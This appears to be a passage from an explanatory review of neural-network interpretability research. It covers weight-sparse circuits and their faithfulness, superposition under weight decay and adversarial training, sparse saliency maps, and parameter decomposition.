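For a given total number of parameters, sparser weights made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Larger models improved this trade-off. However, Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

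Some nodes also kept several meanings, even with extreme sparsity. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over groups of nodes that had other functions too, though much less than in dense models.

It may not be necessary for finding small circuits, either. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of features as those that sparse autoencoders find. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to describe a layer's activations using a few features at a time from a large collection. If the result holds widely, dense models may have usable circuits of neurons despite having far more connections.

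### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit can perform a task without showing how the full model does it. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on three tasks with short English stories, but measured circuit size by the number of nodes, which avoids the problem with counting edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but the advantage was weaker and less consistent on the third.

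Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The model had never learned this nonsense task, so the search had built the behaviour out of parts that normally do something else.

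In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori ran the search 100 times using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, and 77 runs found circuits that reached the required performance. Many of these circuits failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the correct word an average probability of 81% in such sentences. The circuits that failed had apparently chosen the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender.

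Drori mostly replaced deleted activations with zero, and suggests that replacing them with their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, may give more faithful circuits. Drori's results are evidence against this way of finding circuits, but not against sparse training. They also apply to any claim that a training method makes networks easier to interpret because a search finds smaller circuits in them.

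### Whether single connections have a meaning

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted one weight at a time and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, which let them avoid choosing a task. They then had a language model write a short rule for those places. One rule selected the words "import" and "from" in Python code.

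To test a rule, they deleted the weight, then restored it only where the rule applied and, separately, only where it did not. Suppose that deleting the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.0002, this recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the rise only to 0.0009, this recovers 10%. The score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so it is 80%. A rule passed if it scored at least 75% and applied to no more than half of the text.

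The researchers checked each rule on ten further samples of text. These are the shares of nonzero weights that reliably passed:

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same design | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they share a design and training data. It is good evidence that forcing weights to zero makes the remaining ones easier to describe. But about 85% or more of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a meaning that a short rule about nearby words cannot express. A reliable rule also describes only where a weight matters, not what it computes there.

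### Weight decay and superposition

Weight decay can reduce superposition in a toy model. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained networks to reproduce 1,000 features through a hidden layer of 10 to 100 neurons. Each feature has one weight per hidden neuron, and the researchers counted a feature as represented if the vector of these weights had a Euclidean length above 0.5.

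The weight decay ranged from −1 to 1. Positive values shrink the weights as usual, while negative values push the norm of each feature's weight vector towards 1. With negative decay, the network represented nearly all the features, but their vectors overlapped heavily. With strong positive decay, it represented only about as many features as it had neurons.

The researchers changed the weight decay while keeping the data the same, so this is evidence of causation within the toy model. But negative decay adds a force that ordinary training lacks, so comparing a decay of −1 with a decay of 1 exaggerates the effect of changing ordinary weight decay.

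The network also became simpler by representing fewer features. If the frequency of a feature is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, the 50 most common of 1,000 features make up only 60% of all occurrences. A network with 50 neurons and no superposition would not represent the features that make up the other 40%, which is partly why it would be easier to interpret.

Less superposition doesn't guarantee that each neuron has one meaning, either. The hidden neurons in this toy model have no activation function, so two neurons can represent two features in either of these ways:

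| | Weights from feature a | Weights from feature b | Sum of squared weights | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed neurons | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.71 and −0.71 | 2 | 4 |

The two versions produce the same outputs, and neither has superposition because there are as many neurons as features. But in the mixed version, both neurons respond to both features. Weight decay penalises the two versions equally, whereas a limit on the number of nonzero weights favours the separate version. This may be one reason forced sparsity makes individual neurons easier to interpret. An activation function after the hidden layer would also distinguish the two versions, because they would no longer compute the same thing.

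The evidence from real language models is only observational. Liu, Liu and Gore examined four families of open models and found that overlaps in the final layer were the size they would expect from strong superposition. They expect weight decay to suppress superposition in language models too, but did not train any with different amounts of decay. Developers usually train language models with some weight decay, so ordinary amounts evidently do not prevent superposition.

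### Adversarial training and superposition

Superposition gives an attacker extra ways to change a feature. In the network with h = a − b, raising b by 0.1 lowers the output for a by 0.1, although the two features are unrelated. These effects add up when many features overlap. Suppose a feature overlaps with 20 others by 0.1 each, and an attacker may change every feature by 0.05. The direct change is 0.05, and the other features can add 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1, for a total of 0.15, three times the direct change.

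Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Toy Models of Superposition* that vulnerability rose with the number of features per hidden neuron, but they hesitated to apply this to real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 toy networks, each with 100 features and 20 hidden neurons, on data with different feature frequencies. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. But vulnerability dipped when features shared neurons in opposite pairs, as a and b do above.

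Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs under attack, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should weaken the effect they report, since rarer features leave fewer ReLU neurons active for an attack to use.

Gorton and Lewis then trained the same kinds of toy network on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given feature frequency, this adversarial training lowered both superposition and vulnerability. It is less clear that the drop in superposition made the networks robust, because they were often more robust than their superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps between features matters as well as the amount.

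For real images, Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet against attacks of different Euclidean lengths. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately while using the same number of features at a time. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that the activations of robust networks vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if their features overlapped as much as those of less robust networks.

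They also counted how many autoencoder features each image activated in the last stage of the network. The average was 126 for ordinary images, 128 for images altered by a one-step attack, and 351 for images altered by PGD. The PGD result fits the idea that attacks exploit overlapping features, but it is a correlation. The autoencoder may activate more features simply because an altered image produces unfamiliar values.

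If adversarial training does reduce superposition, it could make neurons easier to interpret while making the network rely on more connections. Features that no longer share neurons need more neurons in total, which would fit the evidence that adversarially trained networks have fewer connections they can do without.

### Sparser saliency maps

Adversarial training can also make saliency maps sparser when the attack limits the change to each pixel. Sparse maps are easier to look at, but they can be misleading. Suppose a network's output is the larger of two pixel values, 1 and 0.99. Only the first pixel has a nonzero gradient, so the map is as sparse as possible. But blacking out that pixel lowers the output only to 0.99, because the second pixel's value is now the larger one.

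A dense map can be accurate. The gradient of a linear classifier gives the exact effect of every input, whether the classifier uses one input or a hundred. If adversarial training removes 99 of those hundred inputs, the map becomes sparser because the classifier has changed, but it is no more accurate than before.

Lunk and colleagues describe the sparser maps as more interpretable, but do not test whether people understand the network better. They cite earlier studies in which the maps of adversarially trained networks followed the shapes and outlines of objects more closely. Following an object's shape closely may make a map more convincing to a viewer, whether or not the map is more accurate.

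They also cite a negative result from Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), who analysed linear classifiers. Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable when the input changed, but it could make them less stable relative to changes in the output.

A network may develop less superposition, and so clearer neurons, without producing sparser maps. The robust ResNet18 networks that Gorton and Lewis examined were trained against attacks limited in Euclidean length, and Lunk and colleagues found that training against such attacks on CIFAR-10 did not make gradients sparser.

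To test whether a map is faithful, researchers can remove the pixels it marks as important and compare the effect with removing random pixels. They should be careful when comparing two networks this way, because a robust network may react less to any removal. To test whether maps are useful, they could show people maps from both kinds of network and ask them to predict how each network will classify altered images. If sparser maps help, people should predict more accurately, not just feel more confident.

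### When a connection is the wrong unit

Superposition also affects what a connection's weight means. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calculates the direct effect of each feature in a 2.9-million-parameter model on every other feature and on every possible next text fragment, which gives about 331 million "virtual" weights. Among the weights from the fragment "IN" to possible next fragments, the largest is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight exists because many features and fragments have to share the same 256 channels.

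Helpful and harmful virtual weights occurred at every size, so size was again a poor guide to importance. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the predictions raised the loss by only 0.01. But that left about 99 million weights, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model, so describing the model in clearer units made the list of connections much longer.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) use parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original network. These components are the basic units, rather than neurons or single connections, and each can include a part of every weight. The method looks for components that give the shortest description of what the network does on each input, so that ideally a few simple ones are enough.

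Consider a layer with two inputs and two outputs, where the inputs are always either (1, 1) or (1, −1):

| Connection | Component A | Component B | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), component A alone produces the correct output and B contributes nothing. For (1, −1), B alone is enough. Each input therefore needs one component but two connections. Two other connections would score as useless because their weights are zero, but both components use them. Their weights are zero only because the two components' contributions cancel.

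A layer that had learned only component A would have four weights of 0.5. Measured by connections, its reliance would be more spread out than the original layer's, even though it would have one mechanism instead of two. The main objection to scoring connections one by one is that the scores do not show how many mechanisms a network has or which connections work together, although they can correctly predict the effect of deleting a connection.

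Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the components found by decomposition may reflect the method's training objective more than the network's computation. They prefer to study raw weights in sparse models, where many weights already have a clear role, but their results for dense models support the case for decomposition.

The components are also hard to test, because removing many at once can give the right answer by accident when their effects cancel. One of the method's developers wrote in a comment on Drori's article that this is why later versions removed random subsets during training, and then subsets chosen by an adversary to cause as much error as possible.
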